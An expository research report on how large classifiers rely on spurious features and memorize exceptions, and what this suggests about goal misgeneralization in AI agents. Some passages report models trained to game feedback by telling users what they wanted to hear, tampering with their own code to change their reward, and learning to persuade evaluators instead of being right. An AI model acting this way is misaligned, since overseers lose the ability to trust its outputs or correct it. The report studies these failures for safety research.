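# Memorized exceptions and proxy goals: what spurious reliance in large classifiers suggests about scaled AI systems

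## The question and the terms it needs

Machine-learning systems often rely on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. This is called spurious reliance. The usual example is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained to tell photographs of waterbirds from photographs of landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water, so the classifier can get most answers right from the background alone. A large neural network can also get the exceptions right by memorizing details specific to each photograph. It then finishes training with a perfect score but still judges new photographs largely by their backgrounds.

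Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study spurious reliance in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so they could set how often bird and background matched. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against ocean or lake and 5% against forest, and the proportions are reversed for landbirds. About 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land.

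An agent is a program that acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents in a platform game for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Suppose instead that the coin had been at the end in nearly every training level.

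An agent could then learn to go right and memorize the few odd levels, much as the classifier memorizes the odd photographs. Whether agents and language models acquire goals this way is an open question, and it matters because their training results would look perfect either way.

### Features, groups and errors

Most of the terms for classifiers come from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). The *core feature* (in Waterbirds, the bird) is the part of the input that determines the correct label. A *spurious feature* (the background) matches the label in most training examples but does not determine it. Each combination of label and spurious feature defines a *group* of examples. Waterbirds has four groups: two large ones in which bird and background match, and two small ones made up of *exceptions*, the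 examples in which the spurious feature does not match the label.

*Worst-group error* is the error rate on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}} = \max_{g}\ \Pr(\text{wrong label} \mid \text{group } g).$$

A classifier that used only the background would have an average error of 5% on images like the training set, but a worst-group error of 100%. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss (a measure of error) over all examples, and 56 photographs barely affect that average. *Reweighting* counts examples from rare groups more heavily. The standard version divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86, and the 56 together count as much as any other group.

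A model *interpolates* its training data when it fits every example, giving zero training error. It is *overparameterized* when it has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than it needs to do this. Once a model interpolates, its training error doesn't show which feature it relies on. A network that recognizes birds would have zero training error, but so would one that recognizes backgrounds and memorizes the 240 photographs that don't fit the pattern.

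A network can learn to rely on the background even though the bird always indicates the correct label and the background does so only 95% of the time. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's reliability from its *availability*, which is how easily a given learner picks the feature up (some papers call it extractability). In artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, networks relied more on the shortcut when its signal was strong enough. Similarly, an image classifier shown pictures of a circle and a square relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more of it. Availability therefore depends on both the feature and the learner, so it can't be determined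 from the data alone.

### Goals and the situations that separate them

A goal plays the role for an agent that a feature plays for a classifier. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. The *intended goal* is the one the designers want the system to pursue. A *proxy goal* favours the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but different behaviour in some others. In the paper's running example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

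A *distinguishing situation* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result by the intended goal. To make this exact, write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the average return that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) earns in situation $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$. The situation is distinguishing, with margin $C$, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less than

$$\max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

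If every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for $R$, the situation gives training nothing to correct.

Moving the cheese does not always produce a distinguishing situation. If the cheese sits on the only path to the corner, a mouse bound for the corner collects it anyway. Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidents in the coin game by working out how often an agent that ignored the coin would bump into it. An unusual-looking scene should therefore count as distinguishing only if the two goals would lead to different outcomes in it.

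*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct. Its competence distinguishes this from ordinary failure. Suppose an agent is trained to collect a coin, and the coin is then moved. If the agent clears every pit but ignores the coin, it has kept its capabilities and pursued the wrong goal. If it falls into the first pit, it has lost a capability. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, without claiming that the network represents an objective that it uses to choose its actions.

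The concept also applies outside game-playing. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* treats it as a failure of learning algorithms in general, and Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, give an example from the language model Gopher. They showed it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in each of which the model had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". All ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask something, then answer". Gopher followed a proxy that no example contradicted, and the prompt contained no exceptions to memorize, so this is a simpler failure than the one the bird classifiers display.

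### Wrong goal or wrong reward

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with *reward misspecification*, in which the reward itself is wrong. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by how the system scores on the training reward while it misbehaves. The bad behaviour scores high under misspecification and low under goal misgeneralization, where the agent that runs past the coin gets no reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. This is an example of misspecification because the feedback rewarded the systems for convincing the evaluators.

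Published usage does not always match the score test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assigns incorrect specifications to specification gaming and underspecified ones, which several goals fit equally well, to goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by contrast, attributes goal *misspecification* to under-specification in many cases. When comparing documents, applying the score test is therefore more reliable than going by the label.

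The two failures can also combine, when a flawed reward teaches a model to game its training and the model extends that behavior to new situations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites models trained in environments that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. These models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward.

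Rare distinguishing situations may not correct a proxy if the reward is wrong in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable there, but concede that in practice it may go wrong in just such corner cases. If a human or automated grader makes the same mistake as the proxy, the situation stops working as an exception, because training then rewards the proxy there too.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The paper considers a system that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. Its developers can check answers about temperature, but they have no record of sunshine and so cannot grade answers about it directly. An honest system and one that predicts what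 the evaluators would accept can look the same throughout training. The theorem does not establish how often training produces the second kind, which depends on what the learner finds available.

### Neglecting, memorizing and learning the rule

Suppose training contains a few exceptions with correct labels or rewards. A learner can *neglect* them, failing to fit them because they are too rare to affect the average score much. It can *memorize* them, fitting each one using details specific to it, which doesn't help with similar new cases. Or it can learn the intended rule from them. In the coin game, an agent that neglects the exceptional levels runs past the coin even in training. An agent that memorizes them takes the coin in those levels, perhaps by recognizing the scenery, but runs past it in similar new ones. An agent that has learned the rule takes the coin wherever it is.

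The 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues produced all three outcomes on Waterbirds by training the same network with different procedures. The weight penalty in the table discourages large parameters, which limits how closely the network can fit individual images.

| Outcome for the exceptions | Training procedure | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
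| Mostly neglected | Minimize average loss, strong weight penalty | 64.3% | 78.7% |
| Memorized | Minimize average loss, ordinary weight penalty | 0% | 40.0% |
| Rule mostly learned | Minimize loss on the worst group, strong weight penalty | 2.5% | 15.4% |

Checking training results separately for each group reveals neglect, but only new exceptions reveal memorization. The classifier finding that motivates the comparison with agents concerns memorization. It should not be applied to every system that follows a misleading cue, since many such systems neglect their exceptions instead of memorizing them.

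Real models show a mix of these outcomes. The 40% in the table is well below the 100% that pure reliance on the background would give, so even the memorizing network used the bird to some extent. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines memorization as accuracy on atypical training examples that fails to carry over to the test set. In the paper's own Waterbirds network, error on landbirds over water was 52% in training and 64% on new images. By that definition, memorization accounts for about 12 points of the error on new images, and most of the error was due to neglect.

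Whether a learner memorizes or learns the rule depends partly on whether memorizing is possible. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of an artificial task with the same strong spurious feature. When the inputs contained no details unique to single examples, the model first relied on the spurious feature, then had to shift to the core feature to fit the exceptions. When the inputs included such details, the model used them to fit the exceptions and no longer had to shift. The paper likens this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added another small circle to a planet's orbit whenever the planet moved the wrong way.

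### What to establish about a particular system

Judging whether the classifier finding applies to a given system starts with the proxies available to it, and intuition is a poor guide to which one it will follow. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on objects of various colours and shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams' agents learned from pixels. The preference presumably depends on the particular objects and network, so it has to be measured.

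The next step is to count the training situations that distinguished each plausible proxy from the intended goal, and to check that the reward was correct in them. If there were none, there is nothing to memorize, and the learner's own biases determine which goal it learns. If there were some, it also matters whether the same ones recurred, since a learner has more chance to memorize a situation it meets many times.

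The person then has to find out what the learner did with the distinguishing situations from training. This takes two measurements, one on those situations and one on new situations of the same kind. Failure on both suggests that the learner neglected the training situations, while success on only the old ones suggests that it memorized them. The average score can be good in either case.

The answer may change with the system's size, its pretraining (the broad initial training before any particular task) and its post-training (the later stages that shape its behaviour). In the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models trained with reweighting did better on average but worse on the worst group. The order of training also matters. Brown and Young trained some of their agents on one object and then on another, and preferences from the earlier stage survived the later one, even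 for features that the later goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the later goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have, and reversing the stages could change what they finally pursued. These were small agents in toy mazes, and a language model's training is far more varied, but the result is a reason to examine every stage for proxies, including stages whose data the developers no longer think of as teaching the system a goal.

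## How a large classifier comes to use a spurious feature and memorize the exceptions

The idea that a large network might rely on a spurious feature and memorize the exceptions comes from experiments on model size. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on two image datasets. They reweighted the training loss so that a model could not reach a low loss by neglecting the rare groups.

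### Model size and the worst group

One dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that the classifier has to sort by whether the person's hair is blond. Most of the blond people are women, so gender is the spurious feature and blond men are the rarest group. The researchers trained a ResNet10, a small standard image network, at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% wrong on new photographs. As the width increased, training error fell to zero and average error on new photographs fell too, but worst-group error on new photographs rose above 60%.

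For Waterbirds, they used a simpler model. They passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, combined the resulting features at random, and trained only a linear classifier on the combinations. More combinations make a larger model. The model that did best on the worst group used only 90 combinations, and its error on that group was 17.7% in training and 26.6% on new images. Among the models that classified every training image correctly, the lowest worst-group error on new images was 42.4%.

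On both datasets, the large models did worst on the smallest group (blond men, or waterbirds on land), even though they had fitted every training example in it.

Size had this effect only under reweighting. When the researchers removed the weights and minimized the average loss, small and large models both got many new exceptions wrong. A small model can neglect the exceptions in its training data, while a large one can memorize them without learning to handle new ones. Larger size therefore removed the benefit of reweighting but didn't create the reliance on the spurious feature. If developers trained a system on average loss, these results give no reason to think that a smaller version would have been safer.

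The table gives worst-group error on new examples. Its last row is for artificial data the researchers made to find out what causes the effect.

| Data | Best small model, reweighted | Interpolating models, reweighted | Unweighted models of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% for the largest | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Artificial | 28.5% | levels off near 55% | over 48% |

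Worst-group error depends on regularization as well as parameter count. Sagawa and colleagues also trained large reweighted models with a much stronger weight penalty, which kept them from interpolating, and worst-group error fell well below that of the lightly penalized versions. A small model was still best on CelebA and the artificial data, but on Waterbirds, size seemed to help once the penalty was strong. The unweighted models did poorly at every penalty strength.

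### Two conditions on the data

The artificial data contain 3,000 training examples, each a list of 200 numbers. The first 100 numbers are the core feature, and they scatter around the label (+1 or −1) with a variance of 100. The other 100 are the spurious feature, and they scatter around a second attribute (also +1 or −1) with a variance of only 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the examples.

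To check that the spurious feature was responsible, the researchers replaced it with noise centred on zero. Larger models then did best on the worst group. The researchers next varied the two properties of the data that they suspected.

The first was the share of examples in the majority groups, where the spurious attribute and the label agree. The larger this share, the more increasing model size hurt performance on the worst group. When the examples were split evenly between majority and minority groups, the large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones.

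The second was how noisy the spurious feature is compared with the core feature. The researchers varied the noise in the spurious feature while holding the core noise fixed. Small models outperformed large ones only when the spurious feature was no noisier than the core feature. Increasing model size did harm only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was relatively clean.

### Counting the points to memorize

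Sagawa and colleagues propose that these results arise because training tends towards the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorize. An interpolating model has to memorize every example that its rule gets wrong.

The artificial data are simple enough that we can count the examples a rule gets right. The arithmetic below is approximate and ignores margins, which measure how decisively the rule gets each example right.

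The spurious rule averages the 100 spurious numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the rule almost never gets the attribute wrong. Its only errors are on the examples in which attribute and label disagree, which are 10% of 3,000, or 300.

The core rule averages 100 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 10. That average has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ around a mean of +1 or −1. It has the wrong sign when the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time. So the core rule gets about 476 examples wrong.

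A model therefore has to memorize 300 examples if it uses the spurious rule and 476 if it uses the core rule. The core rule leaves fewer to memorize once exceptions to the spurious rule exceed about 16% of the data. At an even split, the spurious rule would leave 1,500 examples to memorize, which fits the finding that increasing model size is no longer harmful there.

The 16% is a guide, not a measured threshold. An example that a rule barely gets right may still need some memorizing, and one that it gets badly wrong needs more memorizing than one it narrowly gets wrong. A real model can also blend the two rules. The large models evidently did, since they got about 55% of new exceptions wrong, while the spurious rule alone would get nearly all of them wrong.

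By the same count, the artificial data favour the spurious feature. The spurious rule is wrong on 10% of ordinary examples and the other rule on 16%, so a model that follows the spurious rule does well on average error.

### Why memorizing less gives a smaller solution

Sagawa and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why training would favour less memorizing. It gives each input $x$ a score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights, and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. The *margin* on a training example is the score times the true label $y$, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The data are *separable* if some $w$ classifies every training example correctly.

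On separable data, many choices of $w$ fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. With the usual logistic loss it never quite finishes, because larger weights always reduce the loss a little more. The direction of $w$ does settle, however. It tends towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the same, up to scale, as the solution of

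$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

Here $\|w\|$ is the norm, or length, of $w$. Training tends towards the perfect fit with the smallest norm among those with margins of at least 1.

Memorizing an example increases the norm of the classifier's weights. In the simplified setting, each input has one core number, one spurious number and $N$ noise numbers. When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. The classifier can therefore raise its margin on one example by $c$, without noticeably affecting any other, by adding $c/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ times that example's noise vector to the weights $w$ (with the sign of the label). This increases $\|w\|^2$ by $c^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. The more examples the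 classifier memorizes, the higher the norm, as Sagawa and colleagues note in their conference slides.

The proof compares the two rules on this basis. For the spurious rule it puts a weight of 1.3125 on the spurious number, which is enough to give every majority example a margin of at least 1. The exceptions then have negative margins, as low as about −1.6. Raising each of them by 2.61 brings it above 1 and adds about $6.8/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the squared norm. For the core rule, noise spoils the core number in a constant fraction of *all* the examples, and the classifier has to memorize those. Leaving out small terms,

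$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \approx 1.7 + \frac{6.8\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{k\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of exceptions, $n$ is the number of examples and $k$ is a positive constant. If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious rule has the smaller norm.

The full proof also has to cover blends of the two rules. It uses the first formula as an upper bound, since the minimum-norm solution can't have a larger norm than the spurious rule. Within that bound, the solution can memorize at most one majority example in 200. Without the spurious number it would have to memorize far more, so it must use the spurious number.

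### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 of Sagawa and colleagues makes this exact. Write $n_{\text{maj}}$ for the number of majority examples and $p_{\text{maj}}$ for their share of the data. Suppose that

$$p_{\text{maj}} \ge 1-\tfrac{1}{2001}, \quad \sigma^2_{\text{core}} \ge 1, \quad \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} \le \frac{1}{16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}})}, \quad \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} \le \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}, \quad n_{\min}\ge 100.$$

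Then, once $N$ is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. Without noise numbers, the classifier cannot memorize, and reweighted training gives a worst-group error below 1/4. The second result assumes a minority share of exactly 1 in 2,001, a core variance of 1, a spurious number with no noise, and unlimited examples.

These conditions are strict. With the minimum of 100 exceptions, the data must contain at least 200,000 majority examples, and the variance of the spurious number must be below about 0.004. Exceptions make up 5% of Waterbirds, roughly a hundred times the share the theorem allows. The theorem proves that the mechanism can produce worse-than-chance errors in a linear model, but the evidence that something similar happens with images comes from the experiments.

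### Why reweighting stops working

The same theorem covers reweighted and unweighted training, because on separable data both tend to the same maximum-margin solution. A short calculation shows why. Once an example has a comfortable margin $m$, its logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. A waterbird on land has a weight of about 86 in Waterbirds, and

$$86\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-4.5)}.$$

So the weight has the same effect as lowering that example's margin by 4.5. Early in training, when margins are around 1, this is a large reduction, and training adjusts the classifier to correct for it. But margins on separable data grow without limit as training continues. A fixed reduction of 4.5 eventually becomes negligible, and the classifier's parameters end up pointing in the same direction as they would have without the weight.

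Bayat and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 points in two dimensions. When they cut the weight on half the points in one class to a tenth, the classifier took a different path through training but approached the same final direction. When they instead shifted the classifier's scores by an amount that grew with the norm of its weights, the final direction changed.

A small model cannot fit every training example, so its loss never approaches zero and the example weights continue to matter. A strong penalty on the size of a large model's parameters has a similar effect, and so can stopping training early. The argument therefore applies when a model is trained until it fits every example by a wide margin. The interpolating models on Waterbirds came close to this limit, and reweighting made little difference to them. Their worst-group error was at least 42.4% with reweighting and about 44%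 without. Discarding majority examples can work where reweighting fails because it changes which points the model has to fit.

### When the core feature is perfectly reliable

The counting argument depends on a noisy core feature. In Waterbirds, though, the bird always determines the label, so a model that recognized birds perfectly would have nothing to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data may not match real cases in this respect. They suggest that training might still favor the spurious feature over an accurate core rule if the core rule needed a larger norm.

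A later theorem supports this. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a task with 300 input numbers. One equals the label, another is ten times as large and matches the label's sign 90% of the time, and the rest are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples until its loss was around one billionth, and it classified all of them correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the large number agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

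The large classifier uses the spurious number and memorizes the exceptions, again because this gives a smaller norm. A margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core number but only 0.1 on the spurious number, so the squared norms are 1 and 0.01. Using the spurious number leaves each exception with a margin of −1, and raising that to 1 adds about $4/d$ to the squared norm for each one, where $d$ is the number of noise numbers. With 100 exceptions and 10,000 noise numbers, for example, the spurious rule with its memorized exceptions would have a squared norm of roughly $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, compared with 1 for the core rule.

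The core rule here requires no memorizing but still has the larger norm, so the number of memorized examples is a good guide only when both features are about equally easy to use. In general, the comparison is between the norms of the two complete solutions, including whatever each memorizes.

Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the spurious number when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the spurious number is large enough, and the number of input dimensions is at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$, where $k$ is the number of exceptions and $n$ the number of examples. This can happen with fewer parameters than training examples, as it did in their experiment. The model needs only enough capacity to memorize the exceptions, which, when they are rare, is much less than it would need to memorize all the data.

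### How memorizing stops the core feature being learned

In December 2024, Bayat and colleagues built on both earlier analyses to describe what happens during training. Each input in their task has a core number that depends only on the label, a spurious number that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and noise numbers specific to that example. They made the spurious number five times as strong. Gradient descent learns it sooner because a stronger input gets larger weight updates.

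The model had to shift to the core feature to fit the exceptions in the run without this noise, but it memorized them instead when the noise was present.

The difference comes from the update rule, in which an example affects the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. Once the model has memorized an exception, that gap is almost zero, so the example barely pushes the weights towards the core feature. The core and spurious features disagreed only on the exceptions, so no other examples in the data can correct the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

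Theorem 2.2 of the paper turns the two runs into limiting cases for a linear model. It assumes a vanishing weight penalty $\lambda$, a number of examples $n$ that grows fast enough for $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ to grow too, and a spurious feature that agrees with the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. Training accuracy is perfect in both cases. If the example-specific noise shrinks to zero, then on new inputs

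$$\Pr(\text{prediction} = \text{true label}) \to 1.$$

If the noise stays above some fixed level $\sigma_\epsilon$, then instead

$$\Pr(\text{prediction} = \text{spurious attribute}) \to 1.$$

In the second case, the classifier gets essentially every new exception wrong. The theorem requires the spurious feature's strength to be much greater than $\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of noise dimensions and $m$ the number of majority examples. It also requires $d$ to be much greater than $\log n$.

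That last condition looks too weak. The final step of the proof relies on the theorem by Puli and colleagues, which requires $d$ to exceed a multiple of $k\log(3n)$. This is far more demanding because the number of exceptions, $k$, grows with the data. A classifier with only slightly more than $\log n$ noise dimensions would have too few to memorize all the exceptions. It is safer to read the result as holding when the room for memorizing grows faster than the number of exceptions.

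Memorizing is harmful only when it replaces something the model would otherwise have had to learn. In a separate regression task, Bayat and colleagues added random errors to the training targets, so the true function could not fit them exactly. When the example-specific details were faint, the model learned the true function and used the details only to fit the errors. When the details were ten times stronger, the model learned the function only partly and relied on the details for the rest.

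### Signs of memorizing in trained image networks

The theorems concern linear models, but Bayat and colleagues also looked for the same signs in a real network trained on the Waterbirds photographs. They estimated a score for each photograph, defined as how much including it in the training set raises the probability that the network labels it correctly. A photograph that fits a general rule should score low, because the network could learn to classify it from the others. The exceptions scored higher than the majority photographs, as the account predicts.

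Other evidence comes from individual neurons. You et al. searched for a small number of critical neurons by ranking candidates by the size of their weights or gradients. Interfering with these neurons substantially reduced accuracy on the minority groups and hardly affected the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) describes a similar pattern for blond men in CelebA, where switching off fewer neurons was enough to change the network's prediction. These results suggest that the network stores information about the exceptions in a small fraction of its neurons. They are weaker evidence than a direct test on new exceptions, because a general rule that the network had only just begun to learn might also be fragile.

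### Reliance without memorizing

In the noise-free run by Bayat and colleagues, preventing memorization was enough to make the model learn the core feature. Later theory suggests that memorization is not the whole cause, because preventing it is not enough when exceptions are very rare.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network that trains on fresh examples at every step, so it has no fixed set of exceptions to memorize. The core feature is a pair of inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they differ. Neither input alone helps predict the label. The spurious feature is a single input that usually equals the label, so it is much simpler to learn than the core feature.

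They prove that the network learns the spurious feature first and exponentially fast. The majority examples soon have large margins, so they contribute less and less to learning, and the core feature remains suppressed. At the end of the period they analyse, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

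In this report's terms, the network neglects its exceptions. The proof assumes that their share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the core feature but also keeps the spurious one, with separate groups of neurons for each. Together with the noise-free run, this suggests that even a learner that cannot memorize may need enough exceptions and enough time to learn the intended rule.

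*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses the start of training in a simplified model. The core feature's strength competes with the spurious feature's strength multiplied by $2\alpha - 1$, a measure of how unbalanced the data are. If $\alpha$ is the majority share, this factor is 0.9 for data like Waterbirds and zero for an even split. In this model, the loss on the majority falls from the start while the loss on the exceptions rises. This supports Bayat and colleagues' claim that the spurious feature is learned first, but it doesn't establish what the model has learned by the end of training.

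The maximum-margin solution is not the only possible endpoint either. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, examined linear networks trained on squared error, which has a definite minimum and does not drive margins up without limit. Their data fall into clusters. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the size of the weight that the trained network gives to cluster $k$ is

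$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one holding 5% gets 0.05. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. So the large clusters, where the spurious feature holds, dominate when examples within a cluster differ a lot from one another. Lim and colleagues also show that this imbalance can persist under training methods designed to control margins. They found similar patterns in a standard image network, a ResNet-18.

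### How much depends on size and how much on the loss

The size experiments could not show why large models rely on spurious features even without reweighting. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) give an answer for regression, where the model predicts a number. They measure reliance by keeping the spurious part of an input, swapping the core part for an unrelated one, and checking whether the output still varies with the original label.

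Ordinary linear regression does not, on average, rely on the spurious feature when there are more examples than input dimensions and no weight penalty, but adding a penalty makes it do so. The penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data is in the range where a larger penalty still increases this reliance, so tuning a model for average performance can lead developers to make it rely on the spurious feature.

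They then prove that a very large model built on random features behaves like linear regression with an effective penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,r + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

Here $2d$ is the number of input dimensions, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the number of parameters and $\lambda$ the penalty the developers chose. The constants $r$ and $\mu_1$ depend on the function the model applies to each feature, and $r$ measures how far that function departs from a straight line. The first term remains even if $\lambda$ is zero, so overparameterization has the same effect as a penalty.

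The first term does not contain $p$, so in this theory, adding parameters to a model already far past the point of interpolation does not increase its reliance on the spurious feature. The levelling-off near 55% in Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data is consistent with that, although they used a different task and loss. The formula also implies that more data per input dimension reduces the effective penalty.

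Bombari and Mondelli's result is consistent with the earlier finding that a strong penalty helps, because the penalty helped only in reweighted training. There, it stopped the model from interpolating, which kept the weights on the rare groups effective. Unweighted training has no such weights, and a penalty did not rescue the unweighted models of Sagawa and colleagues either.

Changing the loss can also help a large model do well on the exceptions. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, used data much like those in the 2020 analysis. Before computing the loss, they multiplied each training example's score by a factor roughly proportional to its group's share of the data. Exceptions belong to small groups, so this shrinks their scores, and the classifier has to give them a larger margin to reach the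 same loss. Unlike the effect of a reweighting factor, the effect of this multiplier does not fade as the model's weights grow, because it applies to the score, which grows with them.

Behnia and colleagues prove that worst-group error can then become vanishingly small, however rare the exceptions are, if the core signal is strong enough and at least as strong as the spurious one. The number of input dimensions must also exceed a multiple of $n^2\log n$, far more than a model needs to interpolate. A loss that only adds a fixed amount to the scores can fail badly in the same setting. Someone must first label the exceptions in the training data, so the method depends on knowing the spurious feature in advance.

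## Restating the mechanism for goals and testing for it

To apply the classifier account to an agent, each part of it needs a counterpart. The table pairs them.

| In a classifier | In an agent | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Behaviour that earns reward | Loose: a reward scores what the agent did, without showing what it should have done |
| Spurious feature | Proxy goal | Fairly close, but observers have to infer a goal from behaviour in many situations |
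| Small groups of exceptions | Distinguishing situations | Close, though some ways of pursuing the proxy succeed in them |
| Memorized example | A response tied to one situation, while the proxy governs behaviour elsewhere | Close for single decisions, loose for long sequences |

### Where the match is close and where it is loose

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, another name for spurious reliance, but they stress that the agent's shortcut is a reward function rather than a policy. A mouse with a shortcut policy, such as always turning left at the start, would get lost in a new maze. If the mouse instead has a shortcut reward function that rewards reaching the corner, it can find its way there in a maze it has never seen, so it still looks competent.

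Rare distinguishing situations correspond well to rare groups of photographs. However, a classifier that uses only the background gets every exception wrong, whereas a mouse bound for the corner may still pick up cheese that lies on one of several equally short routes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found that partway through training, some agents headed for the top-left corner and went through the cheese whenever it lay on a shortest route. Such situations can teach an agent how to choose between routes to the corner without teaching it to pursue the cheese.

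The match between labels and rewards is weaker. A training photograph comes with the right answer, so a misclassified exception pushes the classifier strongly towards that answer. Elliott and colleagues trained their agents with a basic method called REINFORCE, which changes the network's parameters $w$ after each episode in proportion to

$$\sum_t r_{\ge t}\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t).$$

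Here $r_{\ge t}$ is the discounted reward the agent collects from step $t$ onwards, and the other factor is the parameter change that makes the action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. If the agent never reaches the cheese, every $r_{\ge t}$ is zero and the agent learns nothing from the episode. Many other methods subtract the expected reward, so an episode with less reward than expected makes the agent's actions less likely, but it still doesn't show which actions would have been better. An agent has to find the rewarded behaviour by chance before it can memorize it. It may therefore fail to learn exceptions that a classifier of similar size would memorize.

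An agent also influences its own training data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) names this as a further challenge for any theory of how data shapes a trained system. Suppose the coin is out of place in 5% of levels, and an agent that runs right happens to collect it in a tenth of those. Only 0.5% of its episodes contain a rewarded example of the behaviour the designers wanted, so counting unusual levels can overstate how much corrective experience the agent received.

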